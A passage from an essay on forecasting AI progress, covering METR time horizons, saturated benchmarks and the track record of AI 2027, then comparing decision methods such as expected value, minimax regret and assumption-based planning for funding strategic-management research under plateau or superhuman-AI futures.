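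METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people who are new to it, more like freelance contractors than employees who know the codebase. AI performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work holistically instead of with automatic tests.

### Automating AI research

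OpenAI has published estimates of how often its coding agents complete ordinary research tasks inside the company without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

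Fitting a METR-style curve through the two figures for each month gives a rough estimate of the horizons inside OpenAI. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are weak, since each curve rests on two points and extends far outside the measured range. But it is plausible that agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

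Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that benchmark trends implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

One objection is that some real tasks are impossible as described. If no one could do 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This could explain much of the gap between the METR and OpenAI figures at an 80% success rate, but less of the gap at 50%, where METR's figure is still well over ten times the rough one for OpenAI.

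The 46% figure covers only one band of task lengths, among tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and leaves out the work of deciding what to try. It therefore isn't directly comparable to the trigger for AI research, which is half. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Fortune (2026) reported that in September, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, predicted slower overall progress than such measures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

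Another way to estimate automation is to measure how much faster research has become. A METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trigger would produce a doubling in the simplest case, where AI does half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. But research would also go twice as fast if AI doubled the speed of every step without fully automating any of them.

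Outsiders can't easily tell which is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. However important AI research automation is, it's a poor trigger for a field because the people who would have to act on it can't see it.

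METR has also piloted a more public measure in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task and compared two models rather than AI with no AI, but repeating it with each new model would show whether AI's usefulness to researchers was levelling off.

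Models have done less well on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These failures fit the Brilliant staff scenario, but they fit Superhuman strategist almost as well, because in that scenario AI may still have poor judgement in 2026 and excellent judgement by 2031. The change from one quarter to the next will be more informative. If METR's staff find a tenth of the AI-designed evaluations useful next year and half of them the year after, Brilliant staff will look much less likely.

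### Saturated tests and shifting definitions

Many tests stop being informative before AI stops improving. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to be hard when it came out in 2020, and GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Later models bunched together in the high 80s, even though AI was making some of the fastest progress in its history. Once a test is saturated, its scores level off in every future, so flat scores have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are not evidence of a plateau.

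Newer tests have lasted little longer. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the tests on which the best models were still well below experts. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on its hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

METR has the same problem. In May, it warned on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities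 as increasingly hard to measure.

Replacing a worn-out test creates a different problem, because the new test may itself change the indicator. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The estimated horizons of existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. METR properly re-estimated old models on the new suite. If a planner had compared the old estimates with the new ones, the difference would have partly reflected the change in the test.

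Even when the scale is unchanged, AI's time horizon can double at a steady rate while its ability improves unevenly. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in ability, while the next tenfold rise, to 5 hours, takes much more.

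Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *General capability*. Claims that AI is accelerating or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No measure of AI has this property. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's published figures that the loss on its code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If Lewis is right, this doesn't establish that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. The finding is still good evidence against a plateau in pretraining, because it shows that the loss has kept falling.

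Planners can avoid some of these problems by choosing triggers that depend on who performs better instead of by how much. One example is "AI-designed studies win more than half of blind comparisons with studies by experienced researchers." This trigger doesn't need a scale of ability, and it can't saturate before AI has passed those researchers.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Scenarios with dated predictions give planners a whole set of indicators. In early 2026, AI Futures assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

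The group gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, with 1 meaning on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. That took about six months instead of two, so on a simple count, progress was a third as fast as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, scores were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion.

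The combined figure depends on how the group averages the predictions. Grouping them by subject first gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. AI Futures prefers the lower figures because it sees the main uncertainty as how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce. This seems right, but depending on the method, a headline of "65%" or "75%" can describe the same year and the same evidence.

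The ratio also depends on what counts as the scenario's prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group published, which contained an error. Naam finds a much larger gap, with task lengths in *AI 2027* over 100 times those in real work at OpenAI and Google.

AI Futures calculated new dates by dividing the timings in *AI 2027* by the ratio. In that scenario, the rise from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that everything progresses at the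 same fraction of the predicted pace, which is doubtful because revenue was ahead of schedule while test scores were far behind.

In the scenario, AI speeds up the software side of AI research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. This was one of the predictions furthest behind schedule in the early grading. If AI really is doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, the prediction is now roughly on time.

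The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures (2025) published a new model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months later, AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good forecasters should change their minds like this, but they do it too often for a business school to redesign its curriculum each time.

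### Other forecasts, surveys and markets

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* argued in June 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027. Two years later, three of its eight main predictions looked on track: models overtaking college graduates at knowledge work, steady growth in effective compute, and enormous investment in hardware, which had exceeded even his projections. Two were still unresolved, including the prediction that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and two concerned later years.

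His clear miss was expecting open models to fade while secret algorithms gave the US a lasting advantage. In mid-2026, Chinese open-weight models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The very best models did stay proprietary, and a defender could say he meant only that. But much of the essay's case for locking down the labs depends on the stronger claim, so that is the fairer one to grade. It also helps to say in advance what would reverse a grade, which here might be open models falling more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

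Forecasts over shorter periods have been both too high and too low. Respondents to a survey cited by AI Futures expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress between 2021 and 2023 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics.

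Cotra's own record for 2026 is similar. In January her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative. The November estimate was a working week, or about 40 hours, which is near the top of her range. Planners would have been prepared for this result if they had used her whole range rather than only the median.

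Extending a trend has sometimes worked well. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute drew a straight line through language models' scores on the institute's forecasting benchmark and projected that the models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute concluded that the models had probably matched them.

Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to grade, since it hasn't arrived by most definitions. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date moved from 2061 in one published in 2018 to 2047 in one conducted in 2023. On Metaculus, the median went from about 50 years away in 2020 to under ten by 2025, although its questions set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and a median of about 2043 when it last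 reported in early 2023.

Sarma and colleagues rate the shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal because surveys, markets and computing-based models all show it. One reason for caution is that experts have long tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked, and the 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 24 years away. Another is that the methods are less independent than they look. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If the forecasts all moved after the same few model releases, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

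### The OECD's slower scenarios in December 2026

The OECD paper's four scenarios end in 2030, but their formula gives a task length for any date. GPT-5's horizon of about 2.3 hours is a reasonable starting point for October 2025, when the paper's data end.

| Scenario | Implied length in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | 8 hours |
| Progress continues | 9 hours |
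| Progress accelerates | 10 hours |
| METR's estimate, November 2026 | About 40 hours |

AI has gone well beyond all four. It has nearly reached the 48 hours that "Progress slows" gives for mid-2030, three and a half years early. METR's new suite and the uncertainty about long tasks could explain some of the difference, but probably not a factor of four. OpenAI's falling loss and its agents' rising success rates are also evidence against a stall.

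This doesn't rule out a plateau. Progress could stall in 2027, leaving AI in 2030 far more capable than it is in the OECD's stalling scenario, but no longer improving. The case against a plateau in judgement is weaker still, because METR only recently began to include tasks that test judgement, and there is no comparable data series to extrapolate.

The table also shows that some early readings do little to distinguish the scenarios. If AI had reached 9 hours by now, nobody could have said which of the three scenarios with growing capability was happening. "Progress slows" and "Progress continues" differ by less than a factor of two until early 2028. A committee that had planned its first review for late 2026 would have needed a different indicator, such as whether each doubling was taking longer than the last.

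### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent and so may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Their best example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip and then became the baseline for the semiconductor industry's official roadmaps. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep pace with the law.

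AI companies' statements about their own products also mix forecasts with plans. In 2025 OpenAI said it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in September 2026 it reported, based on its own measurements, that it did. It is now working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates are informative because OpenAI controls much of what determines whether it meets them. For the same reason, meeting them is weaker evidence that AI is predictable than a correct forecast by an outsider would be.

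Indicators can also change behaviour, because once people care about a number, they work to improve it. This is one reason benchmarks become less informative over time. For example, Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a popular leaderboard, but the version it released was substantially different. If a government tied new rules to the share of AI research that is automated, labs would have a reason to define "automated" narrowly.

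Forecasts could have a large effect on a small field. Suppose leading strategy scholars announced that AI would outperform the best boards by 2031. Good students might choose other subjects, and companies might stop training young executives to make big decisions. If so, the best human groups would be worse by 2031 than they are now, and AI could overtake them with less improvement than the scholars expected. An indicator that only compared AI with people would count this as a success for AI. Researchers watching for superhuman strategists therefore also need to measure whether human strategists are getting worse, for example by giving each new class of executives the same simulations that earlier classes took.

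## Choosing a research programme under both futures

Indicators can change how likely each future seems, but they rarely show which one will happen before a funder has to commit money. Suppose a foundation can pay for one ten-year research programme in strategic management. It could fund work that is useful mainly if AI's strategic ability plateaus, work that is useful mainly if AI overtakes the best human groups, or a mixture. The table gives invented payoffs, where a higher number means the programme does the field more good over the ten years.

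| Programme | Plateau | Superhuman future |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau bet | 10 | 1 |
| Superhuman bet | 2 | 9 |
| Mixed programme | 7 | 6 |

The only reason for the foundation to fund the mixed programme is that it doesn't know which future is coming, because in either future one of the bets would do better. It could use several methods to make this choice, which differ mainly in what it has to know to use them.

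### Expected value

Let *p* be the probability of the superhuman future. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the expected values:

- Plateau bet: 10(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 10 − 9*p*
- Superhuman bet: 2(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 2 + 7*p*
- Mixed programme: 7(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 7 − *p*

The mixed programme beats the plateau bet when 7 − *p* > 10 − 9*p*, which means *p* > 0.375. It beats the superhuman bet when 7 − *p* > 2 + 7*p*, which means *p* < 0.625. It therefore has the highest expected value when *p* is between 0.375 and 0.625. At even odds, its expected value is 6.5, compared with 5.5 for either bet.

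The trustees need payoffs on a common scale, but only a rough probability. Two trustees who put *p* at 0.4 and 0.6 disagree quite a lot about AI, yet they should vote for the same programme. Lempert and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses probabilities in long-term planning work out how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

The method fails if the trustees' estimates are 0.2 and 0.8 and no evidence brings them closer. They could average the estimates and fund the mixed programme, but neither would think it was the best choice.

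### Minimax regret

Lempert and colleagues explain that the statistician L. J. Savage described a rule for people who are "vague" about their probabilities, which is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In a plateau, the best payoff is 10, so the superhuman bet has a regret of 8 and the mixed programme a regret of 3. In the superhuman future, the best payoff is 9, so the plateau bet has a regret of 8 and the mixed programme a regret of 3. The mixed programme's largest regret is therefore 3, compared with 8 for either bet, so the foundation picks it.

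The rule uses no probabilities, which is a weakness when the trustees know something about the odds. If they were 99% sure of a plateau, the plateau bet would have an expected value of 9.91 and the mixed programme 6.99, but the rule would still select the mixed programme.

The answer can also depend on proposals that the foundation rejects. Suppose someone suggests a moonshot with a payoff of 15 in the superhuman future and 0 in a plateau. This becomes the best payoff in the superhuman future, so the mixed programme's largest regret rises from 3 to 9. The superhuman bet's largest regret is still 8, and the moonshot's is 10. The foundation would therefore reject the moonshot but switch from the mixed programme to the superhuman bet.

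Lempert and colleagues list several problems with the rule that Savage described, including two that matter for a committee. A view counts equally whether one member or ten hold it, and members can get the result they want by lying about how much weight they give each future.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues keep the idea of regret but apply it to hundreds or even millions of futures instead of two. A computer generates the futures by varying whatever the planners don't know, including how the main forces affect one another. The planners propose a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which that strategy has high regret. They then revise the strategy and search again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this a stress test and emphasizes that the computation isn't meant to improve predictions.

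The revised strategy is usually adaptive, meaning that it specifies in advance how to respond to new information. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, they found no fixed strategy that was robust. They settled on an adaptive one called "Safety Valve", then looked for the futures in which it would do badly, so that decision-makers would know the risks.

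The foundation could do a small version of this by hand. Suppose the trustees want a payoff of at least 5 in either future. The mixed programme meets that threshold, but neither bet does. The trustees then vary the payoffs to see what would make the mixed programme fail. It fails if dividing the work between two subjects lowers its payoff by more than 1 unit, because its payoff in the superhuman future is only 6. The trustees may have spent months arguing about how soon AI will overtake the best boards, when they should have been finding out whether small research groups do good work.

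The planners need a reasonable model of how the futures arise, and a set of futures varied enough to include one close to what actually happens. Lempert and colleagues consider a lack of variety the method's greatest vulnerability, so they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. For a problem with six invented payoffs, running a million cases would make the results look more precise but add little else.

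Robustness is also the wrong goal for some people. Lempert and colleagues give the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a lot for great wealth and who see a missed opportunity as failure. A strategy department that is about to close might be in a similar position. If it needs a payoff of at least 9 to survive, either bet might save it, but the mixed programme can't.

### Assumption-based planning

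Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from a plan that already exists. They developed their method for the US Army, whose long-range planners had been extending current trends into the future. The method has five steps. If the foundation had already chosen the plateau bet, it might go through them like this:

1. Identify the important assumptions behind the plan. One is that boards will still choose their own mergers in 2036.
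2. Work out which of them could fail within the ten years. This one could.
3. Define signposts, which are events that show an assumption is weakening. Insurers might start charging boards less if they follow an AI's advice.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true. The foundation could campaign for laws that require directors to make such decisions themselves.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The foundation could pay a few scholars to work inside an AI company.

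Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, renames the important assumptions "load-bearing". The most dangerous ones are load-bearing and vulnerable, especially if nobody has written them down. In late 2000, he and his colleagues noticed that a manufacturing company's plans assumed the economic boom would continue, and the head of planning seemed surprised when they pointed this out. The market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Dewar still counts this as a partial success because the company was "not entirely surprised". He admits it is hard to count the surprises a planning method has prevented.

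This method needs people who know the plan well and others willing to question it, but no probabilities or computer model. It can't tell the foundation which of the three programmes to start with. The signposts may also be unclear. At an Army workshop, planners found fairly good signposts, such as public demonstrations of the technology, for a future in which enemies could defeat American long-range weapons. But they found no single event that would clearly show the Army was losing its main role in keeping the world stable. AI overtaking the best boards would probably be just as hard to recognise, since nobody has a quick test for it.

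### No-regrets moves, options and big bets

*Strategy under uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 2000; first published in Harvard Business Review in 1997) sorts a company's possible moves into three kinds. *No-regrets moves* pay off whatever happens. *Options* are small investments that let a company expand later if things go well and limit its losses if they don't. *Big bets* are large commitments that pay a lot in some scenarios and lose a lot in others.

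In the early 1990s, for example, a telecommunications company might have considered a $1 billion investment in broadband cable. No market research could show how many people would want interactive television, because it didn't exist yet. The company could buy an option by running small trials, which would give it some information about demand and put it in a good position to expand.

The foundation's two bets are big bets. The mixed programme is a no-regrets move because it does well in both futures, even though it has a regret of 3 in each. The term means only that a move does well, so another move might have done better. People can exploit this by calling a favourite project a no-regrets move and never comparing it with anything else.

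An option for the foundation might be a pilot study, or just a detailed plan for a programme it isn't funding yet. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* similarly recommends that rival governments continue their competitive policies for now, but work out in detail how they could later switch to cooperating on defence and verification. Writing the plan takes little effort and needs no change of policy. It is valuable only if governments could carry it out quickly when the time came, and the essay relies on advanced AI to make that possible.

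Courtney and colleagues also distinguish four levels of uncertainty: a clear enough future, a few distinct futures, a continuous range, and "true ambiguity", where nobody can identify even the range. A plateau and a superhuman future look like the second level, for which they recommend estimating probabilities and doing a standard decision analysis. That returns the foundation to calculating expected value, which requires a *p* the trustees can't agree on. Their sorting of moves is most useful for helping a committee notice that it has listed only big bets, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on each kind of move.

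### What information is worth

At even odds, the foundation would pick the mixed programme and expect 6.5 units. If it could learn for certain which future was coming, it would get 10 in a plateau and 9 in the superhuman future, an average of 9.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 9.5 − 6.5 = 3 units.

Real indicators are less reliable. Suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time in either future. If it points to the superhuman future, *p* rises to 0.8, and the superhuman bet is best, with an expected value of 2 + 7 × 0.8 = 7.6. If it points to a plateau, *p* falls to 0.2, and the plateau bet is best, with an expected value of 10 − 9 × 0.2 = 8.2. The two results are equally likely, so the foundation can expect 7.9. The indicator is therefore worth 7.9 − 6.5 = 1.4 units, a little under half as much as certainty.

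Information is worth something only if it might change the decision. At even odds, a signal has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to have any value. One that is right 60% of the time would move *p* to 0.6 or 0.4, where the mixed programme is still best, so the foundation should pay nothing for it. If the trustees put *p* at 0.1, even perfect information is worth only 0.8, because it would probably confirm the plateau bet.

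Sarma and colleagues think better forecasting is worth investing in even if planners won't commit to a date, because it reduces the risk of surprise and helps planners know when to revisit decisions that depend on AI arriving early or late. The example supports this view if the forecasts are good enough to change what someone does.

### If switching takes years

The figure of 1.4 assumes that the foundation can act on the signal immediately. Suppose instead that it starts with the mixed programme and that payoffs build up evenly over the ten years. The signal arrives after three years, and retraining and hiring take another four. The better programme then runs for only three of the ten years, so the signal is worth 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. If switching took seven years or more, the signal would be worth nothing.

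Dewar and colleagues have a simple procedure for deciding which actions can wait. Planners estimate whether they will get a warning that an assumption is failing. If they expect one, but the action would take longer than the warning allows, they should consider starting it now. If they expect no warning, they can wait only if the action would be quick enough to help after the assumption had failed. A business school needs a year or two to hire a professor who can teach a new subject, but training enough professors for a whole field could take ten years. Because strategic decisions take so long to verify, planners could well get less than ten years' warning.

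Some programmes are easier to leave than others. The mixed programme already employs people who know each subject. Suppose a perfectly reliable signal arrives after two years. The foundation can turn the mixed programme into either bet in another two years, but it needs six to turn one bet into the other. The total payoffs over the ten years are then:

| Starting programme | Plateau | Superhuman future |
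|---|---|---|
| Plateau bet | 10 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 |
| Superhuman bet | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 | 9 |
| Mixed programme | 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8 |

The mixed programme is now the best way to start for any *p* between about 0.19 and 0.81, a much wider range than before. Even the trustees who put *p* at 0.2 and 0.8 can agree on it, though both values are barely inside the range. Companies use real options analysis to value this kind of flexibility when they invest in factories or research.

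Flexibility has drawbacks too. A scholar won't spend five years learning a difficult method if the foundation might drop the subject after two. Lempert and colleagues, who generally favour adaptive strategies, warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so they can leave a hard choice to somebody else.

### If one outcome is irreversible

The superhuman bet could involve closing the courses that train human strategists. If a plateau followed, nobody would be left to teach them, and the field would never recover. If we represent this loss by changing the payoff from 2 to −20, the bet's expected value without any switching becomes −20 + 29*p*. It then beats the mixed programme only when *p* is above 0.9, instead of 0.625.

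The irreversible loss could also come from the plateau bet. In a superhuman future, universities might close strategy departments that had nothing to offer and never reopen them. If the plateau bet were worth −20 in that future instead of 1, the mixed programme would become the better choice at a *p* of about 0.10 instead of 0.375. If both losses were possible, the mixed programme would be the best choice at almost any reasonable odds.

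The result depends on the size of the loss, which is invented. But a foundation doesn't need a precise figure to see that it should separate the irreversible parts of a programme from the rest. For example, it could fund research on superhuman strategists without closing any courses.

### Preparing too early and preparing too late

People often argue for preparing early because being caught unprepared would cost much more than preparing for something that doesn't happen. Ignoring mixtures, it is worth preparing when

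*p* × (cost of being too late) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of being too early).

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, preparation is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 10%. In the foundation's example, either mistake loses 8 units, so if the two bets were its only options, it should prepare for the superhuman future only if *p* is above 50%.

Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument for governments. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators would be in chaos. If it didn't arrive until 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would have spent money sooner than necessary on technical staff and ways to test and monitor AI, but it could still use them.

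But early preparation can do harm that is harder to see, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Complying with regulation costs a start-up proportionally more than a large company, and badly designed rules could block open-source development or defensive uses of AI. The argument that being late is worse than being early can also justify almost any amount of spending. If being late is a million times worse, the formula justifies preparing for a one-in-a-million chance.

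Sarma and colleagues look for actions that are valuable on any timeline. This is sensible, but it avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding whether to take measures that make sense only if AI arrives soon. A government still faces that decision after it has hired experts and built testing centres.

For those, they recommend stating which timeline each policy assumes and reviewing it as evidence arrives. Strict safety requirements in the near future assume short timelines, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes long ones. They also think different policies should respond to different evidence:

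| Type of policy | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, before release | A dangerous model is a threat as soon as it exists |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | Nothing: continue regardless of timelines | Stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Jobs and retraining | Measured effects on work and wages | People can observe these and respond gradually |

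An important exception to the policy on jobs is that governments have to set up retraining programmes and reform unemployment insurance before they see mass layoffs, because both take years. Dewar and colleagues' procedure leads to the same conclusion for any action that takes longer than the warning time available.

A field can also sort its own plans by whether they are useful in both futures or only one. Learning to tell a good strategic decision from a lucky one is useful in both, while closing a degree makes sense only if AI becomes superhuman at strategy. But acting too early may do more harm than acting too late, which is the reverse of the usual argument about AI. If strategy scholars prepare for superhuman AI too late, they may lose students and influence, but other people will probably study the subject. If they stop training human strategists too early, nobody else is likely to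 take over the training.

### Spreading a small field too thin

A small field might not have enough people to do both parts of the mixed programme well. A research topic needs enough specialists to review one another's papers, train students and catch mistakes, and half of a small field might not be enough for either topic. At even odds, the mixed programme is ahead of each bet by only 1 unit, so it stops being the best choice if dividing the work reduces its value by more than 1 unit.

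Minimax regret would hide this problem. If dividing the work lost 4 units, the mixed programme would yield only 3 in a plateau and 2 in the superhuman future. Its largest regret would be 7, compared with 8 for either bet, so the rule would still favour it even though it did poorly in both futures.

One reply is that a field can hedge even if nobody in it does. Half of the departments could make the plateau bet and the other half the superhuman bet. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that whether each investor hedges matters less than whether investors as a whole are diverse enough. If half the people produce half the payoff, the split gives 6 in a plateau and 5 in the superhuman future, 1 unit less than the mixed programme in each. At even odds, the split has the same expected value as either bet, 5.5, but its largest regret is 4, compared with 8 for either bet.

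Splitting the field evenly between the two topics won't work if each topic needs more than half of the field's researchers. In that case, the field should probably choose one topic and leave the other to neighbouring fields. Computer scientists are likely to study superhuman AI whether or not strategy scholars do.

### Concentrating on the future where the work matters most

Some people who work on AI safety think they should plan mainly for short timelines, even if long ones are more likely, because their work would matter more if AI arrived soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two factors in this decision, the probability of each scenario and the impact a strategy would have in it, which the note calls "leverage".

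If the foundation thought good research would matter three times as much in the superhuman future, it would multiply that column of the table by three. At even odds, the superhuman bet would then be worth 14.5, the mixed programme 12.5 and the plateau bet 6.5. The mixed programme would be best only when *p* was between about 0.17 and 0.36. The weighting is valid if the original payoffs measure the quality of the research, but it counts leverage twice if they already measure how much good the research does.

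It is hard to know which future gives research more leverage. Forethought describes its note as rough, and the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, says the usual points in favour of short timelines are important but miss "some major countervailing considerations". In strategic management, research might matter more in a plateau, because people would still be making the decisions it could improve. It might also matter more in a superhuman future, if a few early choices about delegation set the pattern for decades. Giving the plateau three times the leverage would make the plateau bet the best choice at even odds, but the foundation's decision would then depend on a multiplier that nobody has measured.

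A better argument for concentrating is that work aimed at one future may also be useful in the other. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the same forum, expects AI safety work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines are long, but expects work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if they are short. If this held for strategic management, the superhuman bet might yield 5 in a plateau instead of 2, and the mixed programme would be best only when *p* was between 0.375 and 0.4.

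*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that long-horizon work is still useful if capable AI researchers arrive soon, because even a very incomplete research agenda can be handed to them. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Suppose such an agenda raised the plateau bet's payoff in the superhuman future from 1 to 4. If each bet had a payoff of 4 in the other future, each would be worth 7 at even odds, compared with 6.5 for the mixed programme, which would no longer have the highest expected value at any *p*.

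How well the work carries over therefore matters as much as the odds, and it probably differs between fields. An unfinished theory of how to make AI safe would be worth handing to an AI researcher because people would still need the answer, whereas a partial study of how boards choose mergers would be worth handing over only if boards still chose them.

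## Preparing for a plateau: research and practice

If AI stopped improving at the end of 2026, strategy teams would still have an assistant that forecasts about as well as professionals, can finish a week's worth of programming, and proves theorems that mathematicians had left open for years. But on a think tank's research tasks, it would still stop at its first attempt and miss important findings. Many of the experiments that strategy scholars cite used much weaker models from 2023 and 2024, so some of the limits they found no longer apply.

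If AI capability plateaued, the field would have to work out which parts of a strategic decision to give the assistant and how to train people to do the rest.

### The causal ladder

In 2026, *Strategy Science* published a special issue debating whether AI can do strategy. The introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts strategic tasks into four levels, extending the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung "ladder of causation" (association, intervention and counterfactuals).

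| Level | Question | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict | What will happen if the trend continues? | Finds patterns and makes forecasts | Choose what to forecast and how to respond |
| 2. Intervene | What happens if we do X? | Estimates effects and supports experiments | Set goals, check assumptions, weigh trade-offs |
| 3. Extrapolate | What if we did something we have never tried? | Finds analogies in other industries and explores scenarios | Judge whether the analogy holds |
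| 4. Build a new model | What would make a new outcome possible? | Recombines ideas and tests assumptions | Define the problem and commit the money |

The essay uses the delivery company DoorDash to explain the step from level 1 to level 2. Customers with discount coupons buy more, but this can overstate the effect of giving everyone coupons if the coupons went mostly to keen customers. Suppose 30% of people with a coupon place an order and 10% of people without one do. If 25% of those with a coupon would have ordered anyway, the coupons caused only 5 points of the 20-point gap. In Pearl's notation, level 1 estimates P(order | coupon), the chance that someone who happens to have a coupon places an order. Level 2 estimates P(order | do(coupon)), the chance that someone places an order if the company gives them a coupon.

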